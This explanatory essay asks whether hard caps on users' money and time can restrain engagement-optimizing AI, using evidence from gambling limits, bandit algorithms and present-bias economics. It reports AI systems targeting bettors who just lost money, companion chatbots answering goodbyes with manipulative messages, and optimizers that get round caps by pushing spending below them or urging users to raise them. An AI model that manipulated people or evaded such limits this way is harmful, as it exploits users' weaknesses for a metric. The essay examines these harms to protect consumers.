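# Hard limits on users' money and time as a safeguard against engagement-optimizing AI: the evidence from gambling

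## Engagement-optimizing systems and the idea of capping the user

An engagement-optimizing system is software that selects content, offers or replies to increase a measured quantity, such as how long people spend in an app, how often they come back or how much they pay. Video feeds, shopping apps, online casinos and some chatbots use such software. The worry is that a system that gets good enough at this will take more money and time from people than they would willingly give. One proposed safeguard leaves the software unchanged and limits each user to a set number of dollars a month or hours a day, after which payment or play stops. Governments and gambling companies have tried such limits on slot machines and on betting and casino sites for about two decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

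### How the optimization works

Most of these systems run a version of the same loop. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes this loop for "contextual bandits", a common family of algorithms named after the one-armed bandit, an old nickname for the slot machine. In each round, the program reads a context (what the company knows about this user right now), picks one of several options and receives a reward, a number recording how the choice turned out. The reward is often based on clicks, sometimes combined with other signals of revenue or satisfaction. The program then revises its estimate for that option before the next round.

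Suppose a betting company wants to bring back lapsed customers, and its offer engine can send three messages: a plain reminder, a note about tonight's match, or a bonus bet that expires at midnight. The engine sends each message to 100 people, and four, six and nine of them come back, respectively. It then sends the bonus to most people, but still tries the other two now and then in case the early results were a fluke. Of the next 100 people who get the bonus, only five return, so its estimated success rate drops from 9% to 7%, still the best of the three. When the engine also takes context into account, the bonus turns out to bring back 15 in 100 people who lost money the night before, so the engine starts sending it to them first. Nobody at the company wrote a rule about targeting people who had just lost. *Leveraging AI to protect people who gamble*, from the International Association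 of Gaming Regulators (IAGR), describes almost the same case, in which a limited-time promotion follows a losing streak and depends on the customer betting again soon.

*Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (Agrawal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Dream11, an Indian fantasy-sports company whose users pay to enter contests. The system varied the size of the contests offered to each user. Its reward was a weighted sum of revenue (weight 1.0), short-term engagement (0.5) and a stand-in for long-term retention (0.5). In a test on 6 million users in early 2025, revenue rose by 0.42% and the number of daily active users did not change significantly. That increase is a meaningful amount of money for a company of that size, but the average user would not notice it.

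The quantity that the loop raises can also diverge from the goal it is meant to represent. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) followed software agents that chose the wording, timing and channel of messages to 8.8 million lapsed users of a delivery app. Over seven months without help from human marketers, the agents kept clicks on notifications 57% above the level for the app's usual messages. Purchases rose by 0.2%, which is within the margin of error. (All three authors work for Aampe, the vendor.) *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) simulated a case in which a quick signal tracked the business's real goal well from user to user, with a correlation of 0.77, but the message with the strongest signal was the worst one for the goal. A system that optimized for the signal did 50% worse than picking messages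 at random. The user's welfare is even further removed from the signal than the company's goal is, and the loop doesn't measure it unless somebody adds a measurement.

### Extraction and wanted use

Extraction means money, time or other resources that a user gives up beyond what they would choose on calm reflection. If someone plans to spend $50 on an evening at the slot machines but ends up losing the rent money, the first $50 paid for entertainment and the rest was extraction.

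Heavy use looks the same in the data whether users want more or would welcome a limit. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the problem to a bowl of potato chips at a party. If a guest empties the bowl, the host can't tell from that alone whether the guest loves chips and wants more or would be grateful if someone moved the bowl out of reach.

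Their mathematical model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective one. Each item in a feed hooks the impulsive self with probability *p*, in which case the user moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides, and after each item it still wants more with probability *q*. On average, a session therefore contains 1/(1 − *q*) items that the user wanted, followed by *p*/(1 − *p*) that they did not. With *q* at 0.8 and *p* at 0.5, that makes five wanted items and one unwanted. Changing the feed to raise *q* to 0.9 gives ten wanted and one unwanted, while raising *p* to about 0.86 instead gives five wanted and six unwanted. Both changes lengthen the average session from six items to eleven, so a company that compares feeds by session length sees the same improvement. If *p* keeps rising, so does engagement, until the visit as a whole is no longer worth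 it and the user quits outright. Kleinberg and his co-authors assume throughout that the platform only wants its users to be happy, so the problem arises even without greed, though greed can make it worse.

The problem remains even when a company predicts losses directly. Tupikova (2026), in *NYT*, a trade-press summary of a New York Times report, describes a 2023 model at the American betting company DraftKings that scored online casino customers on the losses expected from each promotion and sent more bonuses to those with the highest scores. MobileSyrup's *DraftKings is using AI to target losing bettors with ads* (2026) adds that the company trained a model on its customers' betting records. DraftKings denies wrongdoing; Massachusetts is investigating and Maine is monitoring the matter, according to ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI* (2026). A rich enthusiast who can afford the losses would also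 rank near the top, so a high score alone doesn't show that a customer is being harmed.

### Two places to intervene

A regulator or the company can change the system's objective so that it rewards something closer to what users want on reflection. Alternatively, they can leave the objective as it is and cap the money and time users spend.

Changing the objective addresses the cause of the problem, and *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) reviews a growing line of research that separates what tempts users from what serves them. But the change is difficult, because someone has to define the considered interests of millions of different people, find a signal that measures them, inspect the company's model, and inspect it again after every update. Australian gambling regulators do not carry out equivalent checks themselves, even on machines that never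 learn. According to the Australian Institute of Family Studies' *How electronic gambling machines work*, they neither directly examine nor keep the sheets on which manufacturers set out a game's mathematics, and they leave certification to private testing agencies. Users cannot easily correct the objective themselves, either. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) considers someone who wants calm music while working but whose sessions run longer with something else. To change the recommendations, that person has to use the service less, which means giving up part of what they came for.

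A cap requires much less. Whoever enforces it has to identify the user, keep a running total, and stop the payment or session when the total reaches the limit. They don't need access to the model or a way to distinguish extraction from wanted use, and the regulator and the company don't have to agree on what the system should optimize for. But a cap is blunt, because a $200 limit blocks further spending whether or not the user would have regretted it, and it doesn't restrict how the system gets the user to spend the first $200.

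### Kinds of limit

Limits differ first in what they count. Suppose a player deposits $100, makes 300 bets of $2 in about half an hour, mostly with money won along the way, and cashes out $40. Each type of limit would count a different figure for that session. *Limit-setting in online gambling* (Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the laws of 30 European countries in the autumn of 2024, and the last column gives the number that provided for each type of limit in online gambling.

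| Limit | What it caps | This session | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss limit | Net loss (money staked minus money won) over a day, week or month | $60 | 15 |
| Deposit limit | New money paid into the account over a period | $100 | 18 |
| Wager limit | The sum of all bets over a period | $600 | 14 |
| Stake limit | The size of a single bet | $2 | 14 |
| Time limit | Time spent playing | About half an hour | 10 |

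Loss limits and deposit limits are easy to confuse. Someone who wins $500 in March and leaves it in the account can lose all of it in April under a $100 deposit limit, because they haven't deposited any new money. A $100 loss limit for April would stop them once they had lost $100.

What happens when a user reaches a limit matters as much as what the limit measures. A hard, or binding, limit stops play or payment and stays in force until the period ends. A soft limit triggers a warning, but the user can continue. Australia's Productivity Commission (2010), a government advisory body, likened soft limits to speed alerts in cars, which warn drivers of their speed but don't prevent them from going faster.

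Users can set the limit themselves, or the state or the operator can impose it. When gamblers set a limit on money or time before they start playing, it is called pre-commitment. The case for it, according to *Review of electronic gaming machine pre-commitment features* (Thomas, Christensen and colleagues, 2016), is that people make "cold" decisions at home, where they set sensible limits, and "hot" ones among the lights and sounds of the venue, where they override them. A limit set in advance can hold only if there is no way around it, and full and partial systems differ on this point. In a full system, nobody can play without an identified account, so the running total follows the player from machine to machine. In a partial system, people can play without signing up, or take out their card and keep playing.

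Many writers call full systems "mandatory" and partial ones "voluntary". The Productivity Commission found these labels confusing, because gamblers in either system may still choose whether to set a limit. The Australian Institute of Family Studies' *Pre-commitment systems for electronic gambling machines* lists "mandatory" as another name for a full system but advises against the word in a footnote. Thomas and colleagues use it to mean that every gambler must set a limit, and they note that a gambler can comply by setting one too high to have any effect. In Europe the word also covers maximums that the state sets. Marionneau and colleagues counted eight countries in which online gamblers have to set a limit before they can play, and seven with statutory maximums, including Belgium (€200 a week in deposits with each operator) and Germany (€1,000 a month across all licensed sites). Requiring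 gamblers to choose a limit is very different from imposing one on them, so evidence for one intervention is not evidence for the other.

### Gaming machines, the house edge and the problem gambling score

Much of the evidence comes from electronic gaming machines, called slot machines, poker machines or video lottery terminals depending on the country. These machines are computers running a program that draws random numbers at each press of the button, turns them into symbols on the screen and checks the symbols against a table of prizes. The symbols and the prize table determine the return to player, which is the share of all money staked that the machine pays back over the long run. The remaining share is the house edge. Minimum returns in Australia start at 85%, which allows a house edge of 15%. In Tasmania, the minimum is now 87%, according to the gambling-information site Know Your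 Odds.

The house edge applies to every bet, including bets made with winnings. On a machine with an 85% payout rate, $10 played at $1 a spin, with a spin every five seconds, lasts a little over five minutes on average. Many players mistakenly expect to leave with 85% of their cash.

Expected loss per hour is the stake times the number of spins times the house edge. The Productivity Commission calculated that, with a 10% edge and 1,200 spins an hour, a player loses an average of $1.20 an hour betting one cent a spin, $120 betting $1, and $1,200 betting $10. The Gaming Technologies Association, an industry body, objected that machines take in less than $11 an hour. The Commission replied that this figure is an average over all machines and an assumed 15-hour day, so it has no bearing on what one person playing fast can lose. Luck can outweigh the edge over short periods. In the Commission's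 simulations of one real game, 30% of players were ahead after an hour, but fewer than 1% were ahead after 64 hours.

Researchers mostly measure harm with the Problem Gambling Severity Index, or problem gambling score for short. It has nine questions. According to *One size does not fit all*, a study of loss limits and income, five concern behaviour, such as betting more than one could afford to lose, and four concern consequences, such as money trouble at home. Each answer scores from 0 ("never") to 3 ("almost always"), so the total runs from 0 to 27. The Gambling Commission, the British regulator, gives the usual bands in *Exploring the relationship between gambling activities and Problem Gambling Severity Index*: 1 to 2 is low risk, 3 to 7 is moderate risk, and 8 or more is problem gambling. The index is a survey instrument, and GambleAware (2022), a British charity, points out that it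 was not developed as a clinical tool and that it weights all nine items equally. A person who answers "sometimes" to eight questions therefore gets the same total of 8 as a person who scores 3 on two questions and 2 on a third.

### Why gambling is the best available test

Gambling operators' aims are close to those of an engagement-optimizing system. According to the Australian Institute of Family Studies, designers of gaming machines try to maximise revenue per customer and "time on device". The Productivity Commission's *Gambling* (2010) estimated that problem gamblers account for around 40% of spending on the machines. A limit that works reduces the operator's revenue, as it would for the owner of an engagement-driven app. Online gambling licences generally require identified accounts, so researchers can compare what people did with what they say they did. Policies range from optional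 reminders to the loss limits that the Norwegian state imposes on every player.

Marionneau and colleagues call the evidence relatively patchy and found no research on longer-term effects. Thomas and colleagues note that most trials introduced several features at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the limit itself.

Many gambling products had fixed designs when researchers studied them. A slot machine's prize table does not change because a player is close to a limit, whereas an AI service that learns may find another way to increase engagement. Gambling is moving in that direction. ACMA (2026), the Australian communications regulator, cites a 2024 survey in which online gambling overtook gambling in venues for the first time. Senet's *Artificial intelligence and interactive gambling*, which summarizes the regulator's report, notes that the same models can flag harm early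 or increase how often people bet. There is still little direct evidence on adaptive gambling products. *AI Personalization and Its Influence on Online Gamblers' Behavior* reports that the average stake per session fell between 2016 and 2021 and suggests that algorithmic tuning may explain the drop, but the researchers had no data on what the platforms' software was doing and say that AI's role is an inference.

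The other difference is that gambling mainly takes money, which operators and banks already track precisely. AI services also take time, attention and personal disclosures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes companion chatbots that answer a goodbye with a manipulative message to keep the user talking. The user may pay nothing for the extra time, in which case a spending cap would not limit it.

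## What a cap guarantees and what it leaves open

A perfectly enforced loss limit of *B* dollars guarantees that one account loses no more than *B* with one seller in one period. The seller tracks how much the account can still lose, which is *B* minus everything the customer has staked in that period plus everything they have won, and refuses any larger bet. Someone with a $100 limit who is down $97 can bet another $3 but not another $5. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the software is at getting people to spend, so it holds for both a simple slot machine and a system that learns.

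A cap also limits only what a customer can lose to the sellers it covers. If a customer has accounts with *k* sellers and each applies its own limit of *B*, the customer can lose up to *kB*. Belgium's €200 weekly deposit limit works this way, so someone with accounts on five sites can deposit €1,000 a week. Germany's limit covers all licensed sites together, so opening more accounts doesn't raise it. Finland had only one legal seller, a state-sanctioned monopoly, which introduced a loss limit of €2,000 a month for online slots in 2022, according to *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024). But if even one seller the customer can use applies no limit, the customer's total losses have no upper bound.

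The length of the period matters too. A limit of $2,000 a month allows losses of $24,000 a year. If the limit resets on the first of the month, a customer can lose $2,000 on the evening of March 31 and another $2,000 after midnight. A rolling limit, which always counts the previous 30 days, prevents this.

### An invented example with 1,000 customers

In a made-up example, a seller has 1,000 customers, of whom 900 lose $50 a month, 90 lose $500 and 10 lose $10,000. The government then introduces a loss limit of $2,000 a month, and the seller later gets the middle group to lose $1,000 each instead of $500.

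| Customers | No limit | $2,000 limit | $2,000 limit, middle group at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 light | $45,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| 90 middle | $45,000 | $45,000 | $90,000 |
| 10 heavy | $100,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $190,000 | $110,000 | $155,000 |

The limit cuts total losses by $80,000, all of it from ten people. The seller then recovers $45,000 of that from the 90 people in the middle group without anyone passing the limit. To recover the full $80,000, it would need to raise their losses to about $1,390 each, still well below $2,000. The cap limits what each person can lose, but it hardly constrains the total, which could in theory reach $2,000,000 (1,000 customers at $2,000 each), more than ten times the original figure.

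Real gambling revenue is about as concentrated as in the example, where the top 5% of customers account for 63% of losses and the top 20% for 79%. Forrest and McHale review earlier research in which the 5% of players who staked the most at one online casino produced 49% of its net win. At another, run by the British Columbia Lottery Corporation, the 20% of players who lost the most produced 92%. In Forrest and McHale's own data on about 140,000 British accounts, revenue also depended heavily on a small group, though how heavily varied by product. A limit that only a few customers reach can therefore cost a seller much of its revenue, giving it a strong reason to look for the money elsewhere.

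The limit wouldn't necessarily cause the seller to push the middle group, though. If doubling those customers' losses was profitable, the seller already had a reason to do it before the limit existed. The limit changes the calculation when the seller has to ration something, such as its budget for bonuses. Suppose most of that budget used to go to the ten heavy customers. Once they have reached $2,000, another bonus can't bring in any more money from them that month, so the seller has a reason to spend it on the 90. An offer engine that learns from results would make the same switch even if the limit weren't programmed into it, because bonuses to customers who had reached the limit would stop bringing in more money.

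### What each type of limit misses

Expected loss per hour is proportional to the stake. On a machine like the one in the Productivity Commission's example, with 1,200 spins an hour and a 10% edge, a player can expect to lose $120 an hour at $1 a spin and $600 at $5. A limit of one hour a day allows either stake, so a time limit alone doesn't limit how much money a player can lose.

A stake limit alone doesn't restrict how long someone plays. With a $1 maximum bet, this machine costs the player $120 an hour on average for as long as they stay. Adding a one-hour time limit holds the expected loss to $120, but an unlucky player can lose far more, up to $1,200 if all 1,200 spins lose. A loss limit could stop that player at $120.

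A wager limit does not restrict the house edge. A player who bets the full $600 allowed loses an average of $30 on a game with a 5% edge and $90 on one with a 15% edge. The seller can triple its expected income without any change in the limit by steering people from the first game to the second.

Deposit limits let players bet more than the amount they deposit. A player who deposits $100 and stakes all of it at a 5% house edge gets back $95 on average, stakes that and gets back $90.25, and so on. The bets add up to 100 + 95 + 90.25 + … = 100 / 0.05, or $2,000. At $1 a spin and 1,200 spins an hour, the deposit lasts an hour and forty minutes on average.

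Loss limits directly cap how much a player can lose, but not how long they play. On the machine with the 10% edge, a player betting one cent a spin loses $1.20 an hour, so a $100 loss limit would allow about 83 hours of play on average. A casino has little interest in such a customer, but a company that earns its revenue from advertising might have a great deal.

### How an optimizing seller could respond

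A seller, or a system that it has set up to increase revenue or engagement, has at least five ways to respond to a limit:

- It can raise spending below the limit, as in the invented example.
- It can persuade users to lift the limit, if the rules let them. A message that offers a higher limit at the moment when play stops would reach people when they most want to accept.
- It can recruit more users. Another 1,000 customers like the first 1,000 would double the capped total from $110,000 to $220,000.
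- It can switch to a resource that the limit doesn't count, such as time, attention to advertisements or personal data.
- It can move users to another channel, such as a sister site or a product that the law treats differently.

The guarantee still holds when a company recruits new users or when users spend more but stay below the limit, because each account still loses at most *B*. The other responses get around it. None of them requires anyone at the company to set out to defeat the limit, since a system that tries many options and keeps the profitable ones could arrive at any of them. How often sellers respond in these ways is an empirical question.

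Machine-learning researchers work on a similar problem when they train systems under safety constraints. The usual formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. The system has a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions. The policy earns an expected reward *J*ᵣ(π) and runs up an expected cost *J*꜀(π), and training looks for the policy with the highest reward whose cost stays within a threshold *d*. The standard method turns this into a single problem:

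min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of *J*ᵣ(π) − λ(*J*꜀(π) − *d*)

The multiplier λ sets the penalty for each unit of cost. It rises while the cost is above the threshold and falls to zero when the cost is below it, so the system gains nothing by keeping the cost far below the threshold.

A system in this position often ends up at its limit. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the difficulty there when a small change that would increase the reward would also increase the cost. In most safety problems this happens only some of the time. A robot, for example, can often move faster without hitting anything. But when the reward is the seller's revenue and the cost is the customer's loss, the two are the same money, so raising one always raises the other.

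This kind of constraint differs from a limit on each user because it applies to an average. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which a policy is acceptable if its *expected* total cost is within the threshold. Suppose the seller in the invented example had to keep average losses to $110 a month, the same average that the $2,000 limit produced. It could comply by taking $10,000 each from the ten heavy customers and $10 each from the other 990. A constraint on the average therefore controls the total but can leave a few people with enormous losses. A hard limit on each user prevents those losses but barely restricts the total, so a regulator who wants to control both would need both constraints.

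Either kind of constraint also protects only what it measures. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a system whose objective includes only some of the things a person cares about, in a world of limited resources. They derived the conditions under which indefinitely optimizing any such incomplete objective makes the person's overall wellbeing arbitrarily low. A spending cap protects one of the omitted things, money, but not sleep, attention or privacy.

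### When a cap changes the product

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) shows that a cap can change what a seller wants to build, as well as restrain a seller whose aims stay the same. Its model concerns time rather than money. Each platform first chooses how addictive to make its service. A more addictive service benefits the user less overall but makes each extra minute more tempting. The user then decides which platforms to join and how to divide their time among them, and each platform earns revenue from the time the user spends on it.

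A platform without competitors makes its service more addictive until the user is on the verge of leaving. With the formulas that Ichihashi and Kim use for their plots, this happens at an addictiveness of about 0.31. The user then spends one unit of time on the service and gets no net benefit from it. The same user would spend 0.69 units on a service that wasn't addictive. If a regulator caps time at 0.69, the platform drops the addictive features, because the user would spend all the allowed time without them. If the cap is 0.9, the platform chooses an addictiveness of about 0.21, just enough to make the user spend all the allowed time.

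Competition weakens the effect. With two platforms and a cap of 0.69 on total time, the same formulas give an addictiveness of about 0.09, compared with 0.31 without a cap. It stays above zero because each platform can still take time from the other. Ichihashi and Kim prove that no cap on total time can bring addictiveness to zero when there are two or more platforms. Separate caps on each platform could, if the regulator set them correctly, because a platform can't gain from taking a rival's minutes once its own allowance is full. A shared limit therefore better protects users from adding up allowances from many sellers, but separate limits do more to stop sellers competing for users' time.

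The model is a simple one, with a single representative user and platforms that can adjust their designs freely. It suggests that a low enough cap could remove some of the incentive to build addictive products, a benefit beyond what the cap guarantees. But the cap would have to be set at about the amount of time people would choose to spend on a service that wasn't addictive. Whoever sets it would have to estimate that amount, even though one attraction of caps was that nobody had to measure what users really want.

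### Present bias and the wish for a limit

The case for letting people bind themselves goes back to Strotz (1956), *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Strotz showed that people who make the best possible plan for future spending generally won't stick to it, even if nothing unexpected happens, unless they discount all future dates at a constant rate. He called someone who doesn't notice this and keeps abandoning their plans a "spendthrift". Someone who does notice can choose only plans they expect to follow, or can "precommit" by removing options in advance. Strotz had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, even though this lost him interest he could have used.

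Later economists put this into a simple formula. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, define a person's preferences at time *t* as

*U*ₜ = δᵗ*u*ₜ + β(δᵗ⁺¹*u*ₜ₊₁ + δᵗ⁺²*u*ₜ₊₂ + …)

where *u* is the enjoyment or discomfort felt in each period, δ is ordinary patience and β, if it is below 1, is an extra discount on everything that isn't happening now. They call this present bias.

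In an invented case with δ at 1 and β at 0.7 (a typical estimate for β), a Friday night at the machines brings enjoyment worth 60 that night and money worries worth 80 the following week. On Monday both lie in the future, so the person discounts both by β, compares 42 with 56, and decides not to go. On Friday the enjoyment counts in full, at 60, while the worries still count as 56, so the person goes. A limit set on Monday that holds on Friday would give this person what they wanted on Monday.

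Whether they would set the limit depends on how they expect to behave. O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish "sophisticated" people, who know how present-biased they will be, from "naive" people, who think their future selves will agree with them. A sophisticated person foresees comparing 60 with 56 on Friday and wants the limit, while a naive one expects to compare 60 with 80 and sees no need for it. Most people are probably somewhere in between, but they may still not set a limit. Someone who thinks their β will be 0.85 expects to compare 60 with 68, concludes they will stay home, and skips the limit.

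Without a limit, self-knowledge can even make things worse. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, when the reward is immediate and the downside comes later, people who foresee their own lapses may give in sooner than people who don't. If you know that you will give in on Friday, you have less reason to hold out on Thursday. A limit that covers both days would remove this reason to give in early, because you could no longer expect to give in on Friday.

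A commitment need not be permanent to work. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, studied people who can put their savings into an asset that takes one period to sell. They can always sell, but the delay keeps them from spending the money today, which provides some commitment. The same logic supports a waiting period before a higher gambling limit takes effect. Someone who asks on Friday for a higher limit next Friday is again comparing two future events, 42 against 56, and has no reason to ask. If the increase takes effect at once, they compare 60 with 56 and raise the limit just when they need it.

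Laibson's model excludes contracts that force people to save, partly because people would later renegotiate them. The other party to the contract has nothing to gain from renegotiating in his model, but a gambling company can gain from lifting a customer's limit. A limit that the company can lift on request is therefore weak, even if the customer set it sincerely.

### Why people who need a limit may not set one

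If present bias is common, people should be eager to buy commitments, but for the most part they aren't. Strotz thought the main reason was uncertainty, since people also value keeping their options open. *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (Laibson, 2015) revisits the question with the example of a chore that takes an hour of someone's time, worth $20 on average, and costs them $5 for every day they put it off. Even a fully sophisticated person with a β of 0.7 would rather leave the timing open than accept a free deadline, because some days are much busier than others. If setting up the deadline takes $5 worth of money or hassle, demand for it nearly vanishes, and partial naivety shrinks it further. These numbers concern procrastination, where the unpleasant part comes first, so they don't transfer directly to gambling. It probably still holds for gambling that a little inconvenience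 can be enough to put people off, and that people are more likely to choose commitments if they are free.

People who do commit may choose terms that are too weak. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) tested this in a field experiment with a bank in the Philippines. The bank offered some low-income customers a savings account with fixed instalments and a penalty for missing them, and customers chose the size of the penalty. Of those offered the account, 27% took it. Average savings rose substantially, but 55% of those who took the account defaulted and paid the penalty, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults occurred right after the account was opened, which is hard to explain by bad luck. Customers more aware of their present bias were less likely to sign up, but those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less often. The people most at risk knew they needed some help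 but underestimated how much.

Unlike the commitments in this account, a hard gambling limit stops people instead of fining them. This favours limits because, as John points out, a commitment that removes an option enforces itself, whereas one that only penalises it can fail and leave the person worse off. But the nearly naive can still set a limit too high for it ever to take effect. In a trial with the bookmaker bet365, the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, found that customers who accepted an invitation to set a deposit limit chose limits averaging between £2,429 and £3,021, depending on the design. A few very high limits can raise an average, so many customers may have chosen much lower ones, but limits of that size would still allow most people to get into serious trouble.

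Even perfectly sophisticated users might not set limits that change how companies behave. Ichihashi and Kim consider a version of their model in which a very large number of users each choose their own maximum time. Everyone chooses the highest maximum available, because one person's limit has no effect on how addictive the platforms make their services. All of them could be better off if they cut their maximums together. Maxted (2023) reaches a similarly discouraging result for personal finance. Present bias can do people a great deal of harm, but commitments such as hard-to-sell assets do little to reduce that harm.

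These arguments favour limits that apply automatically, either as a default or as a maximum. They also raise the strongest objection to limits.

### People who spend knowingly

Some people lose a lot of money gambling, can afford it and don't regret it. A cap stops them anyway. Laibson's *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018) uses "paternalism" to mean a policy that restricts people's freedom in order to advance their own interests. A cap is paternalistic in this sense, but it doesn't advance the interests of these gamblers. Suppose that four of the ten heavy customers in the invented example are contented millionaires and the other six are losing their homes. The cap stops the four from spending $32,000 a month on entertainment they want, and it saves the six $48,000 a month. Most people would accept that trade, even with six millionaires and four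 people losing their homes, because $8,000 matters far more to someone who is about to lose a home. But the millionaires can reasonably object to being restricted because other people lack self-control.

One reply is that a limit can enforce the user's own judgement. This argument works well for limits that people set themselves, but it assumes that the self who set the limit on Monday has more authority than the self who wants to play on Friday. O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that such comparisons are problematic in principle, but they side with what a well-informed person would want for themselves ahead of time. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones.

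Strotz was more doubtful. He thought "consumer sovereignty", the principle that people should get what they choose, had no clear meaning here, because a person over time is more like a family of brothers who take turns controlling an estate. He suggested trusting people's decisions about their own future as long as that future wasn't close, and would have let them bind themselves if the commitment started a couple of years later. By that standard, a limit someone sets while opening an account to bet on tonight's match deserves less deference than one they set in a quiet week, and a very high limit set just before betting isn't good evidence of what they want.

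This reply doesn't justify a maximum for people who never chose one. Governments have tried to reduce the burden on these people by letting them show that they can afford to spend more. Belgium allows players to apply for an exemption from its deposit limit. Forrest and McHale describe Dutch plans to check whether customers who deposit more than €700 a month can afford it and to forbid deposits above 30% of income, as well as a British proposal for detailed checks on anyone who loses £1,000 in a day or £2,000 in 90 days. Such checks protect the millionaire's freedom but require some paperwork and loss of privacy, and they may encourage people to use unlicensed sites. They also test only whether someone can afford the losses, so a rich person who hates how much they gamble would pass.

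In Ichihashi and Kim's model, a cap can benefit users even if none of them is mistaken about their own interests. If a cap on everyone leads companies to make less addictive products, even people who would never have asked for a limit can benefit. But the model has only one kind of user, so it can't show how a cap affects someone who would happily spend far more than others, even on a product that isn't addictive.

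## Who chooses the number: trials of online deposit limits

On most betting and casino sites, customers decide whether to have a limit and how high to set it, and the company decides only how and when to ask them about it. Researchers have tested different ways of asking in trials with real customers, mostly for deposit limits.

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether prompts get people to set limits, whether prompts reduce losses, and whether limits reduce losses. If a company shows a prompt to a randomly chosen half of its customers, comparing the two halves shows how the prompt affected limit-setting and losses, because the halves differ only in whether they saw it. But the customers who go on to set a limit chose to do so. They may have been about to cut back anyway, or they may have just lost a lot of money, so comparing them with everyone else doesn't show what the limit did.

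Limits could also reduce losses even if prompting customers to set them has no visible effect on the average loss. Suppose 1,000 customers lose €100 each, a prompt leads 300 of them to set a limit, and the limit cuts their losses by 20%. The average loss across all 1,000 falls by 6%, which is hard to detect because gambling losses vary so much from person to person. If the prompt leads only six customers to set a limit, the average falls by about 0.1%, which is too small for any realistic trial to detect.

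### A prompt for new customers

*Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) reports a trial with Paf, a publicly governed gambling company from Åland, an autonomous region of Finland. From 2016, Paf randomly assigned people to one of four groups as they began to register. One group saw a prompt on the registration form, another just before their first deposit, and another just after it. The prompt asked how much they were prepared to spend and let them enter a weekly limit then or later. The control group saw no prompt but could find the same tool in their account settings. For 90 days after registration, the researchers followed 4,328 customers from mainland Finland who mainly played online slots.

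Customers could choose any amount. A lower limit took effect at once and a higher one after seven days, a delay that should help people with present bias. But when a limit blocked a deposit, customers saw a prompt to click to change the limit.

| Group | Set a limit | Limit-setters who reached it | Limit-setters who raised or removed it | Customers with a net loss | Median net loss of those customers |
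|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt at registration | 45.0% | 47% | 31.4% | 79.1% | 196 |
| Prompt before first deposit | 38.8% | 53% | 29.2% | 80.5% | 180 |
| Prompt after first deposit | 21.9% | 61% | 39.0% | 77.5% | 180 |
| No prompt | 6.5% | 74% | 40.6% | 79.2% | 193 |

Paf treats its financial figures as confidential, so the losses are on a scale on which the median for the whole sample is 100.

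The prompts clearly got people to set limits, and more people did so the earlier the prompt came. But losses hardly differed. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that, among customers who lost money, those in the three prompted groups combined lost about 8% less than those in the control group. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from about 20% less to 7% more. Total deposits and the number of days on which people gambled didn't differ either. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

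The evidence is much weaker for the most frequent gamblers, who matter most. Among the 10% of each group who gambled on the most days, those who lost money typically lost about ten times as much as losing customers in general. Prompted customers in this subgroup lost an estimated 4% more than unprompted ones, but the confidence interval ran from 30% less to 56% more. The subgroup had only 421 people, so the trial could have missed an effect that mattered a great deal to them.

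The many extra limits made so little difference partly because most customers barely gambled. The median customer played on three days out of 90, and about a quarter never came back after the first day. The median weekly limit in the prompted groups was €50, which changes nothing for someone who deposits €20 and leaves. Some heavier players chose limits too high to matter (the top 5% of weekly limits started at between €200 and €500, depending on the group), and others raised or removed their limits. The researchers had no data from other sites, so they couldn't tell whether people who reached a limit at Paf went on gambling elsewhere.

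The same data show that comparing customers who set limits with those who set none is a misleading way to judge the effect of limits. In the control group, customers who set a limit on their own initiative and kept it lost about 2.8 times as much as those who set none. In the group prompted at registration, customers who set a limit and kept it lost about a third less than those who set none. (Both figures cover only customers who lost money.) Limits are unlikely to have caused the whole of either difference. People who seek out a limit probably know that they spend a lot, while many of those who set one when asked, and never need to raise it, are light players.

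Ivanova and colleagues say that their trial tested the prompt and can't show whether limits reduce gambling. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a mandatory limit of a given size. Paf funded Ivanova's doctoral position, and a research council set up by the Swedish operator Svenska Spel funded Magnusson's. After registering their plan, the researchers also changed their main measure from theoretical loss to net loss and decided to concentrate on slot players. These are reasons for some caution, but the result didn't favor Paf's tool. The researchers conclude that companies shouldn't market voluntary limits of this kind as a way to reduce harm until there is evidence that the limits do so.

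### Who sets a limit when asked

People seem far more willing to set a limit when they open an account than later. The bookmaker bet365 told the Behavioural Insights Team that about half of its new customers set a deposit limit, close to the 45% at Paf. In early 2020, bet365 invited 45,000 existing customers without limits to set one, using up to three pop-ups and an email, and only 4% did. Timing probably explains only part of the difference, because most existing customers without a limit have already turned one down.

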